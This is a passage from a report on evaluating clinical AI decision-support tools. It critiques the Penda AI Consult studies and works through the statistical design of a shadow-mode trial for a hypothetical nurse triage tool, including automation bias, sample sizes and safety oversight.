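OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Of the 18 authors, 7 work for OpenAI and 10 for Penda. The groups were allocated at random and the raters did not know which group each note came from, which limits how far these ties could have influenced the results. The researchers published their analysis code, but privacy rules prevented them from releasing the data. An interest in the tool's success is more likely to have affected which questions they pursued, and they put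 little effort into measuring the harm wrong advice might do.

### Wrong alerts

Korom and colleagues reported net reductions in error, but did not report avoided and added errors separately. To do so, they would have needed physicians to judge whether each alert was right, as well as whether the final care was.

On the rating scale for tests, omitting a useful test scored 1 or 2, which counted as an error, but ordering an unjustified test scored 3, which did not. The headline error rate would therefore stay the same if a wrong alert persuaded a clinician to order a needless blood test, which is one likely kind of harm.

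The physicians did record unjustified tests in a separate checklist, which the paper's appendix reports. They found unjustified tests in 15.8% of visits in the displayed arm and 13.9% in the hidden arm. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but commission errors would produce a difference in the same direction. The share of visits missing an important test was lower in the displayed arm, at 32.9% compared with 36.5% in the hidden arm. The alerts may have led clinicians to order more tests, both important and unjustified.

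The colours the tool gave for tests are also open to doubt. Physicians found errors in 29% of the visits that ended red for tests, 33% of those that ended yellow and 31% of those that ended green. Few visits ended red, so the first figure is imprecise, but the colour seems to have been a poor guide to whether clinicians had missed a test. It was a far better guide to errors in diagnosis and treatment.

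None of Penda's 12 safety reports described the tool's advice creating a new risk. That is reassuring about dramatic failures, but 12 reports is a small number, and they depended on staff noticing a problem. An unnecessary test or a slightly worse drug would rarely lead to a report.

The reports also give the clearest example of how hiding the alerts could harm patients. A young adult in the hidden arm who had chest pain and a fast heartbeat later died. The software had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Penda judged that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. An infant in the displayed arm also died after red alerts recommended oxygen. This was early in the study, when the pop-ups were unreliable, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

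### Green ticks and false reassurance

Physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of the visits that ended red for treatment, 54.0% of those that ended yellow and 33.6% of those that ended green. The colours were informative, but a clinician who stopped checking her plan because of a green tick could easily miss a mistake.

The 33.6% is not a rate of omission errors. It appears to combine both arms, since Korom and colleagues classified visits in the hidden arm by the colour the clinician would have seen. Nobody in that arm saw a tick, so it can't have caused their errors. Even in the displayed arm, clinicians would have made many of their errors without the tick. The appendix breaks down errors by clinic, case severity and type of mistake, but none of these breakdowns isolates the effect of the tick.

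In principle, shadow mode makes a direct test possible:

effect of the tick = error rate in green visits, displayed − error rate in green visits, hidden

If clinicians made treatment errors in 37% of green visits when they saw the tick and 30% when they didn't, the seven-point difference would suggest that the tick falsely reassured them. Equal rates would suggest that the tick was harmless.

The alerts change which visits end green, so comparing green visits between the arms can be misleading. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 visits in the hidden arm end green, and 60 of them (30%) contain an error. Suppose also that the green tick has no effect on clinicians, so the same 200 visits end green in the displayed arm, with the same 60 errors. Another 100 visits in the displayed arm begin red but end green because the clinician fixes the problem the tool flagged, and 45 of these contain a different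 error that the tool missed. The displayed arm therefore has 105 errors in 300 green visits, or 35%. The tick would seem to have raised the error rate by five percentage points, although it had no effect.

Comparing visits by their first colour would avoid counting those corrections, but alerts from earlier visits could still affect the comparison. A clinician who has seen hundreds of alerts writes her notes differently, and the tool bases its colour on those notes. The same patient might therefore get a red response in the hidden arm and a green one in the displayed arm.

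The direction of the bias depends on what the clinician has learned from the alerts. If she has learned to treat patients better, the green group in the displayed arm will include more well-treated patients, which could hide real false reassurance. If she has learned only which phrases avoid alerts, the group will include more patients with undetected errors, and the green tick will look more harmful than it is. Either explanation fits the fall in visits that began red. The lower error rate suggests that at least some of the learning improved care.

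Penda could avoid this problem by running the software on the notes first and then randomising whether a green tick appears. Visits with and without the tick would then have similar notes and clinicians. But the missing tick might itself affect behaviour. In an early version without green ticks, clinicians held back in case a yellow or red alert was coming.

### Rewarding clinicians for clearing red alerts

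During the coaching period, Penda told each clinician in the displayed arm what share of her visits ended with a red alert unresolved and which tenth she ranked in among her colleagues. It also publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Managers understood that an unresolved alert could mean the clinician had missed it, left it unread or deliberately rejected it. But rejecting a wrong alert worsened her ranking as much as ignoring a right one.

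One clinician complained that the tool turned red at prescriptions for injections even when the notes said that the patient was vomiting everything. If the complaint was fair, she could clear the alert by prescribing tablets that the patient would not keep down. That would harm the patient even though the clinician had not changed her mind, much as Melissa Beebe drew blood after an alert she believed was wrong. She could perhaps also clear the alert by rewording the note, which would improve her ranking without affecting the patient.

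By the end of the study, at least a tenth of clinicians in the displayed arm left no visits in red. This is ideal use of the tool only if every red alert deserves action. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 red alerts from a later trial at Penda. The panel considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If alerts in the first study were similar, a clinician with 400 visits, of which 35% began red, would have faced about six unsafe or inappropriate alerts, and would have had to clear those too in order to leave no visits in red.

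On the same figures, pressure to comply probably did more good than harm. There were about 22 good alerts for every bad one, so if the pressure made clinicians equally more likely to follow both kinds, the harm would outweigh the benefit only if following a bad alert did more than about 22 times as much damage as following a good one prevented. Penda could still improve the ranking by having physicians review a sample of alerts and giving clinicians credit for rejecting bad ones as well as for acting on good ones. This would take physicians' time, whereas counting red visits does not.

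### A later trial with the tool switched off

Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult 2.0, which again used GPT-4o and which they describe as "almost identical" to the tool in the earlier study. Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

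The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favoured the tool but was not statistically significant.

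Before adjustment, the odds were about 8% higher with the tool, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. Some adjustment was clearly needed because the balance between the two groups varied by clinic. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. But a result whose direction depends on the statistical model is poor evidence of either benefit or harm. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

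The trial did confirm that the tool improved the notes. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to diagnoses, treatment plans and documentation when clinicians had the tool. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both arms, so the extra time seen in the first study may be avoidable.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which could explain a weaker effect. The effect could also be weaker because the trial began four days after the first comparison ended. Many of the same clinicians probably took part in both, and some who had spent 11 weeks learning from the alerts may have been in the group without them. If they kept their better habits, the difference between the groups would shrink.

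This trial is the better test of whether patients benefit, but it shows less about how clinicians respond to advice. Its control group worked with AI Consult disabled, and Agweyu and colleagues report no hidden log of what the tool would have advised. They found that clinicians fully or partly followed 76.8% of the 1,000 red alerts. Without a comparison group whose alerts were recorded but hidden, we cannot tell how often clinicians would have made the same changes anyway, as some did in the first study.

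A hidden log in the later trial would also have helped detect spillover between colleagues in the same clinic. In Penda's first study, one clinician noticed that notes had improved even among people who didn't have the tool. However, the share of visits that began red in the hidden arm stayed at 45% to 50%, so any spillover was probably small. That check wasn't possible in the later trial, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians sharing what they had learned may have masked part of the tool's effect.

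## Designing a shadow-mode trial for a nurse triage tool

Penda's first study hid the alerts from about half of its clinicians, but nobody judged whether each alert was right, so it could not separate the errors the tool prevented from those it caused. A trial can separate them if its designers plan for this from the start. The tool in this example and all its figures are invented. It labels each patient in an emergency department "urgent" or "not urgent" from the age, main complaint and vital signs that other staff enter on arrival. A triage nurse then assesses the patient and chooses between the same two labels. The department sees 150 patients a day.

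### Stage one: hiding every label

In the first stage, the tool runs on every patient and no nurse sees its labels. The tool saves each label, with the time and the input data, before the nurse records her decision. If it ran later, it might use her notes or orders as input, and its label would partly repeat her judgement. Independent physicians decide afterwards which patients were truly urgent.

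Suppose the first 1,000 patients give this result:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse right | 810 | 88 | 898 |
| Nurse wrong | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The tool and the nurses are almost equally accurate, but they mostly make different mistakes. They disagree about 178 patients, and the tool is right about 90, so a nurse who knows only that the tool disagrees has almost no basis for deciding who is right. The department should also break the table down by type of error. If the tool mostly corrects nurses' false alarms but its own errors are mostly missed emergencies, it may be best to stop here.

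The silent stage also has to catch data faults, as it did with the kidney model. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking the model first and recording how often patients fall outside the range it can handle.

Nurses agreed with the tool's wrong label for 12 of 100 patients without having seen it, and this 12% is the baseline for the next stage. With only 100 wrong labels, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, so the department would benefit from running stage one for several weeks to collect more.

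### Stage two: showing the labels to some of the nurses

After stage one, the hospital can randomise who sees the labels, so that both groups work over the same period. Switching on the display for everyone and comparing the results with stage one would be simpler, but the comparison would be weaker because other things change between the two periods. If stage one ran in summer and the live period in winter, nurses might agree with more wrong labels because a crowded department left them less time for each patient. New staff or a training session could also change the result.

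So in stage two the tool keeps running for every patient, but its labels appear only in the displayed arm. Researchers can therefore find the patients with wrong labels in both arms and calculate the trial's main measure:

effect of wrong advice = agreement with wrong labels when displayed − agreement with wrong labels when hidden

The same subtraction for right labels gives the benefit. The trial might find:

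| | Nurse agrees, label hidden | Nurse agrees, label displayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong | 12% | 24% | +12 points |
| Tool right | 90% | 96% | +6 points |

Because there are only two labels, a nurse who agrees with a wrong one makes a wrong decision. In 1,000 patients, the display would therefore add 12 errors where the tool is wrong and remove 54 where it is right. The department would still have to weight the added and removed errors by their consequences, as in the net-effect formula.

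The 12-point difference is a net figure. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call a decision "yielding" if it would match the label only when the nurse could see it, and "contrarian" if it would match only when she could not. If 15% of decisions were yielding and 3% contrarian, the difference would still be 12 points. If none were contrarian, then of every 88 patients nurses would have judged correctly alone, they would have abandoned the right answer for 12, a switching rate of about 14%, compared with 35% among Chanda's dermatologists.

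The comparison is fair only if the display cannot change the labels. At Penda, it may have changed them by affecting how clinicians wrote their notes. The triage tool avoids this by using only data that others enter before the nurse sees the patient.

The tool's label appears while the nurse is assessing the patient, since that is how the department plans to use it. Asking her to record her own decision before seeing the label would be a different intervention and would need a third arm. The hospital should tell nurses in writing that they may overrule the label. A sample of them should also record whether they believed it, so that researchers can distinguish nurses who were persuaded by the label from those who followed it because they felt they had to.

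The trial should measure four other things:

- **Omission errors.** When a blood pressure reading is missing, the tool may return no label, and a nurse who is used to seeing one may take the blank as reassurance. Researchers can compare how many urgent patients nurses miss in each arm when there is no label.
- **Delay.** The useful figure is the time from arrival to treatment for patients who were truly urgent. An average over everyone could improve while these patients waited longer.
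- **Workload.** This includes the minutes each assessment takes and the number of patients whom nurses send to the urgent area.
- **Patient harm.** This includes deaths, collapses in the waiting room and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

### How many patients the trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂, is:

patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

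The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 12% to 24%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.288 ÷ 0.0144, or about 157 patients in each arm. These must all be patients with wrong labels, so if the tool is wrong about one patient in ten, each arm needs about 1,570 patients.

That would be enough if every decision were independent, but some nurses follow advice more readily than others, so 20 decisions by one nurse carry less information than 20 decisions by different nurses. The intra-nurse correlation measures how alike one nurse's decisions are. If the hospital randomises nurses, the required number rises by a factor called the design effect:

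design effect = 1 + (wrong labels per nurse − 1) × intra-nurse correlation

With 20 wrong labels per nurse and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each arm then needs about 306 patients with wrong labels among about 3,060 patients in total. With 16 nurses per arm, each assessing about 200 patients, the whole trial would take about six weeks.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions (all figures are per arm, with 20 wrong labels per nurse for the last column):

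| Rise to detect | Tool's error rate | Wrong labels, if independent | Patients, if independent | Patients, allowing for nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 24% | 10% | 157 | 1,570 | 3,060 |
| 12% to 24% | 5% | 157 | 3,140 | 6,120 |
| 20% to 32% | 10% | 206 | 2,060 | 4,020 |
| 12% to 18% | 10% | 552 | 5,520 | 10,760 |

A more accurate tool needs a larger trial because it makes fewer mistakes to study. Keeping each nurse in the trial for longer reduces the number of nurses needed, but not proportionally. If each nurse assesses twice as many patients and sees 40 wrong labels, the design effect is 2.95 and the trial needs 12 nurses in each arm instead of 16.

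The same problem affects the measure of benefit. Each arm has about 2,750 patients with right labels, nine times as many as have wrong ones. But each nurse triages 180 of them, so at the same correlation they provide only as much information as about 277 independent patients. That is just enough to detect a rise in agreement from 90% to 96%.

The trial is too small to answer some of the most important questions. If a third of the wrong labels are missed emergencies, it has only about a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 24% in those cases alone. To detect a fall in serious harm from 2% to 1.5% of patients, it would need about 10,800 patients per arm, before allowing for differences between nurses. The trial can measure how nurses respond to the labels, but a finding of no difference in deaths would be only weak evidence that the tool is safe.

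### Randomising patients, nurses or shifts

If the hospital randomises patients, each nurse sees the label for about half of their patients. Differences between nurses largely cancel out because every nurse has patients in both arms, so about 1,570 patients per arm may be enough. The software can assign each patient at registration. Some trials assign patients by odd and even record numbers, but staff can predict those, so a hidden random assignment is safer.

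A nurse may treat a label she sees half the time differently from one she always sees. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. They suggest that a judge who wanted to be consistent might have ignored the scores, or applied patterns he had learned from them to cases without one. The trial's researchers tested for such spillover and found none, but acknowledged, as Wang and Baiocchi note, that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

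Wang and Baiocchi model what happens if people rely on a tool more as they see it more often. Suppose the triage label raises a nurse's agreement with wrong advice by 4 points when she first sees it, and by another 8 once she is used to seeing it for every patient. If the trial shows her the label for only half of her patients, then in a simple version of their model the additional increase is about 4 points instead of 8. The trial would report a total increase of about 8 points, instead of the 12 expected after full adoption.

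Randomising patients can instead make the tool look more helpful than it would be in full use. Raji and Liu describe people who respond less as "high risk" predictions become more frequent, because they can only act on so many. For example, a nurse might check on every patient labelled "urgent" when she sees 10 such labels in a shift, but not when she sees 20.

Randomising nurses avoids both problems because each nurse sees the label for all her patients or for none. It roughly doubles the number of patients the trial needs, and with only 16 nurses per arm, chance could put most of the experienced nurses in the same arm. The hospital should randomise within bands of experience and make sure senior nurses do not routinely take the sickest patients.

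Randomising shifts is a compromise. Either everyone on a shift sees the labels or nobody does, so colleagues cannot read them off one another's screens. If each shift had five wrong labels and the within-shift correlation were 0.05, the design effect would be 1.2 and each arm would need about 1,880 patients. But the same nurses work both kinds of shift, and habits they form when labels are displayed can carry over to shifts when they are hidden.

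I would randomise nurses in this trial, because the department wants to know what would happen if they saw the label every time. This is also the usual choice in trials of algorithmic advice. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 of them and found that 69% randomised the people making the decisions and 19% randomised individual decisions. These percentages are approximate, because they used an AI tool to find and screen the papers, with one human reviewer correcting its work. If nurses shared so much information that the arms could not stay separate, the hospital would have to join with others and randomise whole departments.

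### Leakage, novelty and fatigue

Nurses in the hidden arm may hear from colleagues at handover that the tool is bad at spotting sepsis or good with chest pain. If they in effect learn the label for a quarter of their patients, the 12-point difference shrinks to 9, and detecting it takes about 90% more patients. The hospital can keep labels off shared screens and ask nurses what they have heard. If nurses' agreement with the hidden labels, both right and wrong, rises well above its stage-one level, leakage is a likely cause.

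Leakage can also happen when both arms share beds. Wang and Baiocchi note that decision-makers can affect one another when they compete for limited resources. If the label leads displayed-arm nurses to send more patients to the urgent area, patients in the hidden arm may wait longer for a place. The trial would then overestimate how much the display reduces delay, because part of the gap would come from longer waits in the hidden arm.

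The effect of the display may also change over the six weeks. Nurses may at first follow the label because it is new, then start to ignore it after enough false alarms, or they may check it carefully at first and gradually stop. Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review looked at how the effect changed with repeated exposure. Wang and Baiocchi divide the overall effect at any point in a trial into two parts:

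overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the effect of seeing the advice for the first time at that point, and the habituation effect is the difference that earlier exposure makes. The "skilling effect" compares how people perform after losing the advice with how people perform who never had it. If it is negative, the tool has made its users worse at working alone.

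To measure all of these, they propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always receive the advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop receiving it at different times. This design needs far more people than one department employs. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising individual decisions did, even when exposure had a strong effect. They suggest considering a simple comparison of two groups when there are few participants.

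The department could still use the idea in a short final phase by splitting each arm in half at random. This would give four groups of eight nurses: those who always saw the labels, those who never saw them, those who had just started seeing them and those who had just stopped. Comparing each of the last two groups with the nurses who never saw the labels would give estimates of the immediate and skilling effects, though rough ones with only eight nurses per group.

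If the tool's benefit fades, nurses may have begun to follow it blindly or to ignore it, and the two problems need different remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which has happened. The triage trial could also plot its two measures week by week. A growing effect on agreement with wrong labels would suggest over-reliance, and a shrinking effect on agreement with right ones would suggest fatigue.

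### Deciding who was truly urgent

Two physicians should independently judge each patient's urgency, and a third should settle disagreements. None of the three should see the tool's label, the nurse's decision or the trial arm, and someone should first remove any remarks in the notes that reveal this information. A physician who knows that the nurse and the tool both chose "not urgent" may be more inclined to agree.

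The physicians have to review at least a random sample of the patients on whom the nurse and the tool agreed, and the analysis has to give the sampled patients extra weight. Reviewing only the disagreements would save time but ruin the main measure, because it would miss every patient for whom the nurse agreed with a wrong label. In stage one, the nurse and the tool agree on 822 patients and are both wrong about 12 of them.

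Even a few mistakes by the physicians can mean that the trial needs many more patients. Suppose they misjudge 5% of patients at random. Among 1,000 patients, they would mark 45 of the 900 right labels as wrong and 5 of the 100 wrong labels as right. Almost a third of the 140 labels marked wrong would then be right. Because nurses agree with most right labels, their apparent agreement with wrong advice would rise from 12% to 37% when the advice is hidden, and from 24% to 47% when it is displayed. The difference between hidden and displayed would fall only from 12 points to 10, but detecting it would take about 2,670 patients per arm instead of 1,570, before allowing for differences between nurses.

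The physicians should also judge urgency by what the patient needed on arrival, using early signs and test results rather than later outcomes, which treatment can change. As with the children in intensive care in Toronto, successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If displaying the tool's labels led to faster treatment, more of the correct labels in the displayed arm would be counted as wrong, and the tool's benefit would be mistaken for automation bias.

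*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes the general problem. Evaluating a model on everyone introduces "outcome bias", because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Using only people who received no intervention avoids this but can introduce selection bias, since staff choose whom to help. A randomised control group avoids both. In the triage trial, researchers should therefore measure the tool's own accuracy in the hidden arm, where its labels could not have affected care. (Nurses still treat those patients, so this is its accuracy under usual care.)

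### Updating the model during and after the trial

The developers should not change the model during stage two. If they released a new version in the third week, the trial would average the effects of two tools, and nurses' experience with the first would partly shape how they reacted to the second. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, argues that conventional randomised trials are too slow and rigid for software that keeps changing, and favours adaptive trials. That objection is reasonable for a trial lasting years, but less reasonable for one that freezes the model for six weeks. The developers can also run a new version silently alongside the old one, as long as nobody sees its labels.

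Retraining the tool after the trial can bias its risk estimates. According to *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), the first model estimates the risk of an outcome in patients whose doctors have not seen a score. A second model, trained on data collected after the scores went live, estimates the risk when doctors have seen the first model's scores and acted on them.

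Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs get worse in the waiting room. When the tool labels them urgent, nurses see them promptly and only 10% get worse. The original model is no less accurate than before, but the prompt care it led to has lowered the recorded rate. A model retrained on these records would learn that the pattern is fairly safe and might label such patients "not urgent". If nurses followed it, the rate could return to 40%.

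This may happen with real hospital data too. OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions at two American health systems. The simulation tested retraining a model after use, building a new model after another had been in use, and running two models at once. It showed that using predictive models can make such models perform worse.

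Developers can retrain the tool on records from the hidden arm, because the display has not altered them. After the trial, the hospital could keep hiding the label for a small random share of patients, which would provide more of these records and also let it check whether the benefit lasts. Hiding the label becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that the display helps. Joshi and colleagues suggest adaptive trials for continuing validation but warn that these may not keep up with improvements in the technology.

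### When the hidden tool flags a patient in danger

Eventually a nurse will send a patient to the waiting room when the tool's hidden label is "urgent". In the arm of the Penda trial where alerts were hidden, a patient died after several alerts that the clinician could not see. A hospital that leaves the log unread until the trial ends is still responsible for such cases, because it chose not to look.

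Acting on every hidden warning would also cause problems. In stage one, when the tool and the nurse disagreed about a patient, the tool was right barely half the time, so many of the interruptions would be mistaken. They would also take staff away from other patients and turn the hidden arm into a second displayed arm.

A better rule would cover only the warnings most likely to be right. Suppose the stage-one log shows 10 patients per 1,000 whom the nurse judged "not urgent" and the tool labelled "urgent" with very high confidence, and 9 of the 10 were truly urgent. Leaving such patients in the waiting room would be hard to defend. In stage two, the software could send these cases to a senior doctor outside the trial, who would examine the patient and decide what to do. A hidden arm of 3,060 patients would need about 30 such checks. All existing alarms, such as those for dangerously low blood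 pressure, should stay on for everyone.

The doctor's visits need not spoil the main measure, because the nurse has already recorded her decision by the time he arrives. She could, however, learn something about the tool from which patients he visits, so he might also check a few others at random. The visits would make the hidden arm safer than ordinary care, so the trial would measure patient harm less well. That seems acceptable, since the trial is too small to measure rare harms well anyway.

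Stage one needs the same safeguard once there is enough evidence to set the rule. Until then, nobody knows whether the tool's confident warnings are any better than the rest, so the researchers should review the log every few days.

*Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine* recommends setting escalation and stopping criteria before limited live use. For this trial, an independent committee should review every death and every collapse in the waiting room, and be able to switch off the display. The committee should not stop the trial merely because nurses agree with more wrong labels when they can see them, since the researchers expect some increase. If the result matched the earlier example, the displayed arm would have about 37 more errors where the label was wrong and 165 fewer where it was right.

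The committee also has to allow for repeated checking. If it checked the data five times and stopped whenever a difference reached the 5% significance level, a display with no effect would have about a 14% chance of appearing to have one. The committee should require stronger evidence at the early checks. I would require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because adopting a harmful display could affect every patient for years, whereas abandoning a useful one by mistake delays its use.

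If researchers deliberately made the tool mislabel half of the cases, they would need about 314 patients per arm instead of 1,570, before allowing for differences between nurses. But if agreement with wrong labels rose from 12% to 24%, the false labels would cause about 19 more wrong decisions about real patients, who could not benefit from those labels. The tool's unaltered advice also includes mistakes, but it is right nine times in ten, so patients could benefit from it.

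Deliberate errors belong in simulation, where they can't harm patients. Before stage two, the department could take the tool's real mistakes from the stage-one log, remove identifying details and have nurses judge those cases in a training room. If most nurses accepted "not urgent" labels for obviously sick patients, the hospital could redesign the display before anyone used it on the ward.

### DECIDE-AI and Article 14

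The first weeks of stage two fall under DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early, live evaluations of AI-based decision support. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as emphasising clinical performance, safety, human factors, how users interact with the system, and the setting. For the triage trial, that means reporting how nurses used and overrode the labels as well as how often the tool was right. As a reporting guideline, DECIDE-AI does not require a hidden arm or set a minimum sample size. The randomised comparison has separate guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for its protocol and CONSORT-AI for its report.

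Early live evaluation also has a safety purpose. In a letter to *Nature Medicine* quoted by HealthExec, the Oxford surgeon Peter McCulloch and colleagues argue that developers must test how safe an algorithm is when it influences human decisions, and that going straight to large trials would expose many people to risk. The department could follow this advice by starting stage two with a few nurses and a doctor watching. Such studies of nurses are still rare. Of the 13 reports that met El Arab and colleagues' full definition of an agentic system (one that carries out several steps towards a goal and adapts along the way), only two evaluated nurses working with the AI in live care.

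*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply each system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) will require the organisation using the system to give those people the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*.

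Article 14 names automation bias, so the Ohio State researchers slightly overstate their complaint that it does not address how AI shapes the overseer's decisions. But the article requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not help much. Lyell's students knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong and still followed many of the wrong ones. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A hospital could meet the requirement with a training slide, and the displayed-minus-hidden measure would show whether its nurses still followed wrong labels afterwards.

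These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which CMS notes include medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists emergency patient triage systems in Annex III, which points to the earlier date, but a triage tool may also count as a medical device. A hospital planning this trial would be prudent to prepare for December 2027.
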